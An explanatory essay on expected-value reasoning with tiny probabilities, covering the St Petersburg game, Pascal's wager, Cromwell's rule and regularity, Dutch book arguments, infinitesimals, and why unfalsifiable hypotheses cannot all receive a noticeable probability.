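# Tiny probabilities and hypotheses that cannot be disproved in expected-value reasoning

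## Expected value and very small probabilities

Expected-value reasoning is the standard method in decision theory, the study of rational choice, for comparing options whose results are uncertain. The reasoner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. This works well for most decisions. But because value and probability are multiplied, a large enough stake can offset almost any low probability, so a claim that is almost certainly false can determine what one ought to do. Mathematicians noticed this problem in the early eighteenth century. A common response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, to which people often reply that the unlikely claim can't be disproved.

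### Credence, utility and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Utility is the number a decision theory assigns to an outcome to represent how good it is for the purpose of choice. Expected value is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. When the values are utilities, decision theorists call this sum expected utility. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) writes the expected utility of an option X as EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), where the sum runs over X's possible outcomes o, and p(o) and u(o) are each outcome's probability and utility.

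House insurance shows how a small probability can decide a choice. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, the chance that it burns down this year is 1 in 1,000, and a policy costs $400. Without the policy, the owner's expected loss is 0.001 × $300,000 = $300, so buying it leaves her $100 worse off on average. It may still be worth buying, because losing her home can be far more than 750 times as bad for her as losing $400. If she assigns a utility of −1 to paying the premium and −2,000 to an uninsured fire, her expected utility is −1 with the policy and 0.001 × −2,000 = −2 without it, so she buys the policy.

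The same arithmetic applies to probabilities far smaller than those insurers deal with. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that saves one life for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so the rule favours it, and many people would agree. But a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves ten in expectation, so the rule favours it too, even though choosing it means letting one person die and almost certainly saving no one.

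One argument for maximising expected value is that, over many gambles, the average result is very likely to lie close to the expected value. This gives an insurer with a million policies a good reason to follow the rule, but it gives little reason to the donor in the last example, who would need about 10²⁶ attempts before a single success became likely. Kosonen concludes that the long-run argument cannot show that one should always maximise expected utility, since in some cases the policy most likely to turn out best is to refuse gambles that are very unlikely to succeed.

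A different argument rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent chooses as if she were maximising expected utility if her preferences meet four conditions. She must be able to rank any two options. Her rankings must be transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Mixing the same chance of some third option into both sides of a comparison must not change her ranking. And if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must prefer some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefer Y to some other gamble between them. Much of the dispute over tiny probabilities is about whether a rational agent must meet all four conditions.

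### The rules of probability

Credences count as probabilities only if they fit together in certain ways.

- No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
- The probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1. In the simplest case, P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- If A and B are exclusive hypotheses, so that at most one of them can be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
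- A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts: P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The rule about conjunctions follows from the others. If A is true, it is true either with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Since the last term cannot be negative, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Suppose a stranger claims to own a gold mine. The probability that he owns one and intends to give you half of it is no higher than the probability that he owns one. Adding detail to his story cannot make it more probable, even if it makes the story easier to picture.

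Two people can follow all of these rules and still assign very different credences to the same claim, such as 0.9 and 0.0001.

Bayes' theorem governs how a credence should change with evidence. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability given to H before E is taken into account, and P(H | E) is its probability once E is known:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

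Suppose burglars break into a warehouse on one night in 1,000. The alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a break-in and 1% of nights without one. In 100,000 nights, there are 95 alarms from the 100 nights with break-ins and 999 false alarms from the other 99,900. A guard who hears the alarm should therefore have a credence of 95/1,094, or about 8.7%, that burglars are inside. The alarm makes burglars almost ninety times more probable, but they are still probably not there. It is still sensible for the guard to check, given what a burglary would cost. If the alarm sounded equally often with and without burglars, hearing it would leave the guard's credence at one in 1,000.

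### The St Petersburg game

The best-known case of small probabilities taking over a calculation is a gambling game. The bank flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars: $2 for heads on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third. The probability that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible outcome adds exactly one dollar to the expected value, and the outcomes never run out:

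(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A player who maximises expected money should pay any finite sum for one round. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that she will win no more than $4 three times out of four. If the bank stopped after thirty flips and paid nothing when all thirty were tails, the expected value would be $30. The rest of the full game's infinite expected value depends on a run of thirty tails, which has a chance of less than one in a billion.

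The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli invented an earlier version of the game with a die, in which the prize doubles with each throw until a six appears. He sent it in 1713 to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French mathematician who had written on games of chance. Richard Pulskamp translated their exchange in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Montmort replied that the problem had no difficulty but did not work it out, so Bernoulli did in February 1714. Suppose the game is worth x and a six on the first throw pays one coin. The player has a one in six chance of winning that coin and a five in six chance of facing the same game with every prize doubled, which must be worth 2x. Hence x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = −1/4, a negative price for a game that can only pay out. Bernoulli took this absurd answer as a sign that the true sum was infinite,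 and he blamed the rule of expectation. He wrote that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. The philosopher Bradley Monton translates "counted for nulls" as "assumed to be zero". For the same reason, Bernoulli thought a ticket in a lottery with one or two great prizes was worth less than its arithmetical share of the pot.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, gave a different explanation. In a letter of 1728, which also introduced the simpler coin-toss version (with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on), he argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. The game is worth 13 coins if larger sums would please him no more than 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million), and less than three if the pleasure of money grows with its square root.

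Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli arrived at nearly the same idea independently. He published it in 1738 in the journal of the Imperial Academy in St Petersburg, from which the game takes its name; the English version is *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). As the History of Economic Thought Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, Daniel made two changes. He let the utility of wealth rise more and more slowly as wealth grows, and he valued a gamble by its expected utility instead of its expected return. He took utility to be the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. For a player who starts with nothing, the dollar version of the game then has an expected utility of

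(1/2 × log 2) + (1/4 × log 4) + (1/8 × log 8) + … = 2 log 2 = log 4

which is the utility of $4 in hand.

Daniel and Cramer keep the probabilities unchanged and value the prizes at less than their face amount. Nicolaus instead ignores the very improbable prizes and counts the rest at full value, and he was not persuaded to change his view. He told Cramer that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they regard the loss as practically certain, not because they consider what a fortune is good for. In 1732 he objected to Daniel that the problem had always been about what one player justly owes another for a place in the game, not about pleasure.

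He admitted that his proposal had a weakness, because nobody can say where negligible probabilities begin. There is hardly more reason to treat a probability of 1 in 100 as zero than a probability of 1 in 99. His own calculations show the difficulty. In 1728 he ignored the prize of 16 coins, which has a probability of exactly 1/32, and valued the coin game at 2 coins. In his letter of 1732 he included that prize and got 2½. Cramer replied that he could ask himself how much wealth would be enough for him, but he would never be able to fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

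Diminishing utility became a textbook idea, but it does not fully resolve the paradox. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the paradox back. For a player with logarithmic utility, prizes of e to the power 2ⁿ dollars again give utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Discussions now usually define the prizes as 2ⁿ units of utility instead of money. Nicolaus's rule, whatever its faults, still gives a finite answer for this version.

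Doubting that a bank could honour such an offer does not make its expected value finite unless one is completely certain that the bank is lying. Any credence above zero that the offer is honest, multiplied by an infinite expectation, is still infinite. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson made this point in 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It applies to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that anyone who makes such an offer is a liar.

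### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal used the same multiplication to argue for religious belief. Others had reasoned in similar ways before him, but he explicitly framed the question as a decision under uncertainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes Ian Hacking calling it "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". There are two acts, wagering for God or not, and two states of the world, in which God exists or does not. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* gives the standard table, in which p is the credence that God exists and A, B and C are finite utilities. The last column, added here, shows the expected utilities.

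| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | A | ∞ |
| Do not wager for God | B | C | pB + (1 − p)C, which is finite |

It makes no difference how comfortable the unbeliever's life is, or how small p is, so long as p is above zero.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* sets out one version of Pascal's argument that needs no probabilities. In this version, the unbeliever suffers an infinite punishment if God exists, and the believer is slightly better off even if God does not, with 250 units of utility to the unbeliever's 200. Belief is then the better choice whether or not God exists. However, few unbelievers would accept that believers are better off if God does not exist, and without that assumption the argument again has to multiply the probability of God's existence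 by infinity. The best-known objection is that the argument leaves out other gods, who might reward and punish differently. The infinity also matters less than it seems to, because Pascal's mugging, a later relative of the wager, gets a similar result from the promise of an enormous but finite reward.

### Two ways of treating a probability as zero

An unbeliever who wants to avoid the table's conclusion may say that she treats p as zero. She could mean that her credence in God's existence is 0, and that she rules it out as completely as a round square. Or she could mean that her credence is tiny but above 0, and that she ignores it when deciding how to live. The first is a claim about what to believe and the second is a policy for making decisions, and a person can accept either without the other.

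A shuffled pack of cards shows the difference between giving a possibility zero credence and ignoring it in a decision. The pack has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, all equally probable. Nobody can consistently give every order a credence of zero, because the credences must add up to 1 and one of the orders will occur. Still, someone offered a bet on one particular order might reasonably decline to consider it, whatever the prize.

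Nicolaus Bernoulli conflated ignoring a small probability when choosing with believing that the outcome is impossible. In 1714 he wrote about the just price of a gamble, which is a matter of choice, but by 1728 he was describing the ordinary gambler as someone who regards the great prize as impossible, which is a matter of belief. Monton, who revived the proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, applies it only to choice, arguing that people making decisions should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities attached to them. Kosonen also discusses ignoring small probabilities separately from assigning zero probability.

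The reply "you can't disprove it" concerns what to believe, and at most it shows that a credence of exactly zero would be a mistake. It does not establish what the credence should be instead. Someone who already gives the claim a tiny probability, and ignores it in practice, can accept the reply.

Ignoring a small probability, unlike setting it to zero, also leaves room to respond to new evidence. Suppose the warehouse guard ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance of burglars. When the alarm sounds, his credence rises to 8.7%, and he can start taking it into account. If his credence had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero under Bayes' theorem, and he would have continued to ignore the possibility.

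## Why possible hypotheses are rarely given probability zero

No alarm can move a warehouse guard who starts with a credence of zero in burglars, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior. If P(H) = 0, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

for any evidence E whose own probability is above zero. It makes no difference how strongly the evidence favours H.

The statistician Dennis Lindley drew a practical rule from this and called it Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states that nobody should give an event probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false, or probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley advised giving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, even to the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. Otherwise,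 an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

Suppose each moon sample's result is 1,000 times more likely if the moon is made of cheese than if it is not, regardless of the earlier results. Someone who starts by giving the cheese hypothesis a probability of one in a million reaches about 0.1% after the first sample, 50% after the second and 99.9% after the third. If they had started at zero, they would still be at zero after a thousand samples.

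Philosophers use the name "regularity" for the general principle that only impossible claims get probability zero. They disagree about what "impossible" should mean. In Lindley's rule it means logically contradictory. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, defines it as ruled out by whatever the person is already certain of. Someone who is certain that there are no ghosts, and so gives their existence probability zero, breaks Lindley's rule but not Easwaran's version.

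The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both defended regularity on the grounds that updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise a prior of zero. Lewis added that a person should be able to learn anything that might be true. If she learns something, E, to which she gave probability zero, the theorem requires dividing by P(E) = 0 and gives no answer.

Easwaran, who rejects regularity, replies that nobody has to define conditional probability by that formula. Karl Popper and others treated it as basic, so that P(H | E) can have a value even when P(E) is zero. On their accounts, a person can abandon a credence of zero only by learning something else to which she gave zero. This doesn't help the guard, because an alarm sounds on about 1% of nights. Its probability is well above zero, so hearing it will never change his credence of zero.

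### A bet that can lose and cannot win

Skyrms also gave a betting argument, which treats a credence as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain regards 30p as a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If her credence is 0, the fair price is nothing, so she should be willing to give the ticket away. She would then owe £1 if it rains and gain nothing if it stays dry, so she would risk a loss with no chance of a gain.

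*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this kind of deal an "almost-Dutch Book". A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee her a loss. In an almost-Dutch Book, the loss is possible but not guaranteed, and no possible gain makes up for it.

The same post extends the argument to people who never explicitly assign a zero. Someone might have a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in rain with heat. Her credences imply a probability of zero for rain without heat, even if she has never considered that possibility. She will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. The two payouts cancel if it is rainy and hot, and neither bet pays if it stays dry, but she loses £10 if it is rainy and cool.

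Easwaran thinks the argument depends on assuming that a person must accept a bet whose price exactly equals its expected value. He would assume only that she buys below that price and sells above it, and leave open whether she trades at exactly that price. Ordinary Dutch books still work, because a guaranteed loss remains a loss after each price shifts by a fraction of a penny. The argument for regularity fails, because it requires her to sell the ticket for exactly £0. A person with credence zero can refuse to give it away because she might lose and cannot win. This is a fair reply, though she is then treating the event as a real possibility, which no one could tell from her credence alone.

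A person might also choose zero for convenience. For example, giving the St Petersburg game a probability of exactly zero would keep its infinite expectation out of any calculation. Kosonen finds this ad hoc, since a credence should respond to evidence and not to the trouble it causes in decisions. Betting arguments might seem open to the same objection, because they too start from a bad result. Kosonen, following Lewis, answers that the lost money is only a symptom of the real fault, which is that someone vulnerable to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction.

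### Log-odds

Lindley allowed probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, argues that 0 and 1 are not probabilities at all, even in logic. He compares them to infinity, which is not an integer because nobody can reach it by counting.

His argument changes the scale on which one measures belief. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, O = P / (1 − P). In this form Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

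odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Log-odds in decibels are 10 × log₁₀(O), where O is the odds, and each piece of evidence adds or subtracts decibels.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 | 19.96 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999999 / 0.000001 = 999,999 | 60.00 |
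| 1 | infinite | +∞ |

The guard's prior of one in 1,000 is −30.0 decibels. The alarm is 95 times more likely to sound on a night with burglars than on one without, which adds 19.8 decibels and brings his estimate to −10.2 decibels, or a probability of 8.7%.

Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999999 changes it by less than 0.01 but takes 40 decibels of evidence, twice as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99. Reaching 1 or 0 would take infinitely strong evidence.

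The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than Yudkowsky claims. It shows that finite evidence cannot move anyone to or from a probability of 0 or 1, which Bayes' theorem already implied, but not that nobody may start with one of those probabilities. Giving up the two numbers also conflicts with the rules of probability, which assign 1 to "rain or no rain" and 0 to "rain and no rain". Yudkowsky accepts that mathematicians would have to derive some standard theorems again, but replies that in the real world even a die is not certain to show a number from one to six, because it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. This is a good reason to doubt one's list of possible results, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the die will either show a six or not.

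### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

Regularity has more serious difficulties when there are infinitely many possibilities. Easwaran considers a dart with a perfectly sharp point, equally likely to land anywhere on a square board, and asks how probable it is that the point lands exactly on the vertical line through the middle. The probability of landing in a strip around that line is 1/10 if the strip is one tenth as wide as the board, and 1/1,000 if it is one thousandth as wide. The line lies inside every such strip, so its probability is below 1/n for every whole number n, and the only ordinary number that fits is 0. Yet the dart could land on that line, and it has to land on some vertical line.

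The pack of cards in the previous section had finitely many orders, but with infinitely many equally probable lines, giving each line any ordinary probability above zero would make the total exceed 1. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, gives the dart and a coin that lands heads forever as obvious problems for regularity. A fair coin has a 1/2ⁿ chance of landing heads n times in a row, so the probability of an endless run of heads is below every ordinary positive number.

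Lewis and Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The logician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that such numbers can obey the usual laws of arithmetic. One proof starts with all the true statements about real numbers that a certain formal language can express. It then adds a symbol c and statements that c is greater than zero and less than each positive real number. Any finite set of these statements can be true together, because some ordinary number is small enough to serve as c. By a theorem of logic, there is then a number system in which all the statements are true, and c is an infinitesimal in that system. If the dart's probability of hitting the line is infinitesimal, it is greater than zero, so regularity seems to hold.

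Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this does not work for the coin. Suppose a machine tosses two fair coins once a second forever, starting the first at second 1 and the other at second 2. Let x be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.

- The second coin goes through the same kind of endless sequence, only a second later, so the probability that it always lands heads is also x.
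- From second 2 onwards, the machine tosses both coins at the same moments, so the probability that the first coin lands heads on all of those tosses is x too.
- To land heads every time, the first coin must land heads at second 1, with probability 1/2, and on all later tosses, with probability x.

Hence x = x/2, and x = 0. The algebra is as valid for infinitesimals as for ordinary numbers.

In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Howson (2017) replies that Williamson's argument is mistaken. He argues that a corrected version counts against a basic assumption about shifting a sequence of tosses, not against regularity. But it seems odd that starting a second later should change the probability of endless heads. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* similarly reports that when all the outcomes are equally likely, moving or rotating a simple set of them can change its regular probability.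 If so, physical laws that are the same at every place and time could not determine such chances.

Infinitesimals also fail to cure the stubbornness that made zero objectionable. Easwaran's proof needs only the rules of probability. Suppose A has an infinitesimal probability and B an ordinary one. Then

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a hypothesis A has an infinitesimal probability and evidence B has an ordinary positive one. P(A | B) × P(B) equals the probability of A and B together, which cannot exceed P(A), so P(A | B) must also be infinitesimal or zero. Someone who replaces his zero credence in ghosts with an infinitesimal therefore satisfies regularity, the requirement that possible hypotheses get a probability above zero, but no evidence of ordinary probability can raise his credence in ghosts to an ordinary positive number.

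Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality, whether "possible" means logically or metaphysically possible. His *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* proves that under every assignment of probabilities, uncountably many genuine possibilities each get zero, an infinitesimal, a vague probability or none at all. According to the slides for his *Staying Regular?*, failures of regularity cause trouble for conditional probability, for the usual formula for independence and for expected utility theory. The independence formula counts two events as independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, so an event with probability zero counts as independent of itself, since 0 = 0 × 0.

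Easwaran accepts that possible events can have probability zero, but uses other parts of a person's state of belief to distinguish them from impossible events. That state includes her conditional credences and the set of possibilities she has not ruled out, as well as the probabilities she gives to events. Given that either the dart hit the line or 2 + 2 = 5, she should be sure that the dart hit the line, even if both had probability zero beforehand. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, agrees that this approach ranks possible events above impossible ones, but gives a counterexample to the wider ordering of events.

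These cases may not matter much outside philosophy. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that scientists never encounter endless coin tosses or perfectly precise spinners. He argues that ordinary probabilities can handle the related cases they do encounter, if one chooses a distribution that is regular enough for the purpose.

### When a zero-probability outcome should matter

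Hájek devised two gambles to illustrate a problem he sees for expected utility theory. Someone tosses a fair coin forever. In the first gamble, the player goes to heaven if every toss lands heads. In the second, she goes to hell if every toss lands heads. Otherwise, nothing happens in either gamble. The first gamble is clearly better. It dominates the second because it is never worse, and it is much better if every toss lands heads. But if an endless run of heads has probability zero, both gambles have an expected utility of zero, so under the theory she may choose either.

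Hájek and Easwaran suggest that expected utility should be silent about ties, so that dominance can break them. Kosonen shows that this conflicts with the axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. Take three options and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility:

- X pays $10 if every toss lands heads, and otherwise nothing.
- Y pays $1 if every toss lands heads, and otherwise nothing.
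- Z is a certain loss of $10.

With dominance as the tiebreaker, X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. The fourth axiom, Continuity, then requires some gamble between X and Z to be better than Y. A gamble that gives X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1, has an expected utility of p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−10), which is always below zero. The expected utility of Y is zero, so every such gamble is worse than Y and the axiom fails.

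A defender of the standard theory can therefore keep all four axioms only by permitting the dominated choice. Kosonen notes that decision theorists usually avoid the conflict by defining dominance so that it ignores states of zero or infinitesimal probability. Under that definition, expected utility theory no longer violates dominance, but it still ranks the chance of heaven and the chance of hell equally. Infinitesimal probabilities do not help if they only break ties, because the gamble is still worse than Y for every p.

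### No minimum above zero

The exceptions all involve infinite precision or endless sequences, and few claims that people defend with "you can't disprove it" do. For example, the claim that a spirit will drown a city of a million people unless the mayor stops whistling contains no contradiction, and ordinary evidence could make it more or less probable. Cromwell's rule therefore applies, and a credence of exactly zero is a mistake.

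The rule sets no minimum above zero, so it allows a credence of 10⁻³ or 10⁻³⁰. With a million lives at stake, the expected loss is 1,000 lives at the first credence and 10⁻²⁴ of a life at the second. Evidence can still raise the smaller credence to about one half, if there are fifteen independent observations that are each 100 times as likely if the spirit exists as if it doesn't. Someone who wants the mayor to act on the larger credence needs evidence for it, since at most a thousand mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a credence of 10⁻³.

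## Why unfalsifiable hypotheses cannot all get a noticeable probability

A hypothesis is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. The claim that a spirit drowns cities becomes unfalsifiable once its defender adds that the spirit leaves no trace and may wait any number of centuries to act. It is easy to give one such claim a probability above zero, but anyone can invent rival claims that are equally hard to disprove, and the probabilities of all these rivals cannot add up to more than 1.

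Suppose that n exclusive hypotheses each have a probability of at least ε (the Greek letter epsilon, standing here for any number above zero). Since at most one of them can be true, the probability that one or another is true is the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at least n × ε. No probability exceeds 1, so

n × ε ≤ 1, and therefore n ≤ 1/ε

The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 100%. At most ten such hypotheses can therefore each have a probability of 10% or more, at most 100 can each have 1% or more, and at most a million can each have one in a million or more. These limits apply whatever the hypotheses are about and whether or not anyone can test them.

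The limit does not determine which hypotheses get more probability. Someone can give 60% to one unfalsifiable claim if all its rivals together get no more than 40%. But she needs a reason to favour that claim, and "you can't disprove it" isn't one, because the same is true of the rivals.

### A thousand gods at 1% each

If a thousand religions each teach that their own god is the only one, a woman who cannot disprove any of them might decide that an open mind requires her to give each god a credence of 1%. Her credences would then add up to 1,000%, but they should add up to at most 100%, because no more than one of these gods can exist.

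A bookmaker can exploit this by offering her, for each god, a ticket that pays $100 if that god exists. At a credence of 1% she considers $1 a fair price, so she buys all the tickets for $1,000. At most one of the gods exists, so she collects at most $100 and loses at least $900. This is a full Dutch book, with a guaranteed loss, so Easwaran's objection to the betting argument for regularity does not apply. She loses even if she only buys tickets for less than she considers fair. At 50 cents a ticket, she pays $500 to collect at most $100.

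The guaranteed loss disappears only when the tickets cost 10 cents or less. A price of 10 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.1% in each god. Those thousand credences already add up to 100%, which leaves zero probability that none of the gods exists. If she thinks that possibility is 90% likely and has no reason to think one god more likely than another, each god gets 0.01% and a ticket is worth one cent.

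She could refuse to deal with the bookmaker, but her opinions would still conflict. If she considers each of the thousand gods 1% likely, the probability that one of them exists comes to more than 100%. The conflict is easy to miss because a person who hears about the religions one at a time, years apart, can answer "maybe 1%" every time without adding up the total.

### Claims that can be true together

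The probabilities of several claims can add up to more than 1 if the claims can be true together. A forecaster might give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain, a 70% chance of wind and a 50% chance of frost. These add up to 180%, which is consistent because the same day can be wet, windy and frosty.

The probabilities of the claims on a list add up to the expected number of true claims. Each claim adds 1 to the count if it is true and 0 if it is false, so its expected contribution is its probability. The forecaster, for example, expects 1.8 of her three predictions to come true on average. When at most one claim on a list can be true, the expected number of true claims cannot exceed 1, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

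A believer in local spirits could therefore give 1% to each of a thousand spirits that can all exist together. Her credences also add up to 10, but this only means that she expects ten of the spirits to exist on average. By her own credences, $1,000 worth of tickets would return $1,000 on average, and the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit. Before calling someone's credences impossible, one has to check that the claims exclude each other. For example, the claims that a god rewards kindness and that a god answers prayers can both be true, because the same god could do both.

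Claims that exclude one another are still easy to produce. One could be that the spirit will drown the city unless the mayor taps his desk exactly once each morning. In other versions, he must tap exactly twice, exactly three times, and so on through the whole numbers. Nobody can disprove any of these versions, but at most one is true if there is only one spirit and it requires one exact number.

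### What a failure to disprove is worth

Going unrefuted for a long time supports a claim over a rival only if this was more probable under the claim than under the rival. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in which evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. If the evidence is equally probable under both, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

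The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the best-known example of an unfalsifiable hypothesis in a 1952 article. He imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this if the person added that the teapot is too small to be seen through even the most powerful telescopes. Russell thought it would be absurd to conclude from this that other people have no right to doubt the claim. He also wrote that if ancient books affirmed the teapot and schools taught it to children, doubters would begin to look eccentric.

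Astronomers searching for a teapot that their telescopes cannot detect are certain to find nothing whether or not it exists, so an empty search should not change anyone's credence. With telescopes that had a 90% chance of spotting the teapot, an empty search would be ten times less likely if the teapot existed than if it did not, and would cut the odds in its favour by a factor of ten.

Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim could have failed it. Someone might predict that a new comet will appear on a particular night, when the chance of that happening if her theory is false is 1%. If a comet does appear, the odds in favour of her theory are multiplied by 100. The theory gains this support because it would have been refuted if no comet had appeared.

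Strictly unfalsifiable claims can never gain support in this way. For any observation E that might or might not occur,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The prior probability of H is a weighted average of the two credences a person might end up with, one if she observes E and one if she doesn't. If observing E would raise her credence above the prior, not observing E must lower it below the prior. So if no evidence could lower the probability of H, none could raise it either, and it will always stay at the prior.

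Many claims become unfalsifiable only after they have failed a test. Suppose someone starts with a credence of one in a million that there is a teapot of any size, and nine tenths of that is for teapots large enough to see. Astronomers then search thoroughly and find nothing, and the person claiming that the teapot exists says it must be a tiny one. He may be right, but tiny teapots had a probability of only one in ten million before the search, and they have practically the same probability after it. Limiting the claim to tiny teapots makes it harder to disprove but no more likely to be true.

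### Picking out one hypothesis

The teapot's prior is low because teapots are made on Earth and nobody has reported launching one. The teapot is also only one of many objects that someone might have named. A person who gives it a 1% probability because nobody can rule it out should do the same for an orbiting saucepan, a boot and perhaps 10,000 other kinds of household object. These claims do not exclude each other, so a bookmaker could not guarantee a profit by betting against her. But she would have to expect about a hundred kinds of household object to be orbiting the Sun.

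Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake "privileging the hypothesis" and illustrates it with a murder in a city of a million people. The police have no witnesses and no fingerprints. A detective names one resident and suggests considering him as a suspect because he could have done it. If the murderer lives in the city, the probability that this man is guilty is about one in a million, or −60 decibels on the log-odds scale. Raising that probability to one half would take 60 decibels of evidence, such as three independent clues that are each 100 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The detective has no clues, and by asking whether anyone can rule the man out, he skips the stage of the investigation that needs most of the evidence.

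The fact that someone makes a claim is sometimes evidence for it. If a neighbour who was looking out of her window during a crime names a man as the culprit, the police should take her seriously, because she is far more likely to name him if he did it. But nobody could have seen Russell's teapot, so people are equally likely to say it exists whether or not it does, and their saying so doesn't change the odds.

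RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* applies Yudkowsky's phrase to the fear that a future AI will punish people who did not help to create it, and compares this fear to the theist's reply that you can't prove God impossible. It observes that people give negligible possibilities a noticeable probability, so their probabilities sum to much more than 1. The article concludes that treating beliefs as probabilities makes spurious ideas seem more respectable than they are. This can happen when someone invents a number and then calculates with it. But the excessive total is visible only because people have put numbers on their beliefs, and someone who worries about a thousand gods without using numbers makes the same mistake but can't detect it by adding up the probabilities.

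### Sharing a total of 1 among infinitely many hypotheses

There are infinitely many versions of the spirit, demanding one tap, two taps, three taps and so on. They cannot all have the same ordinary probability above zero, because the total would exceed 1. But each can have some probability above zero if the probabilities shrink quickly enough. If the first version gets 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the total is exactly 1. This satisfies regularity for the list, although the hundredth version gets less than 10⁻³⁰.

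This leaves open which hypotheses should come first. One answer is the complexity prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit (a single 0 or 1) needed to describe it. If the shortest description in some fixed language is L bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed priors of this kind in the 1960s. Ten more bits of detail about the spirit's wishes make the hypothesis 1,024 times less probable. A spirit that demands a million taps may get more probability than one that demands 483,917, because "a million" takes fewer bits to describe.

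The weights could easily add up to more than 1. There are 2ᴸ different strings of L bits, so if every string described a hypothesis, the weights for each length alone would add up to 1. A language in which no complete description is the beginning of another avoids this problem. For example, the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

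The Kraft inequality guarantees that the weights in any such language add up to at most 1. Tossing a fair coin repeatedly, and writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, produces a random sequence of 1s and 0s.

- The probability that the tosses begin with a particular description of length L is 2⁻ᴸ.
- The tosses cannot begin with two different descriptions, because the shorter of the two would then be the beginning of the longer.
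- These events are therefore exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

The argument works for an infinite list as well as a finite one. If the weights add up to less than 1, dividing each by their total turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

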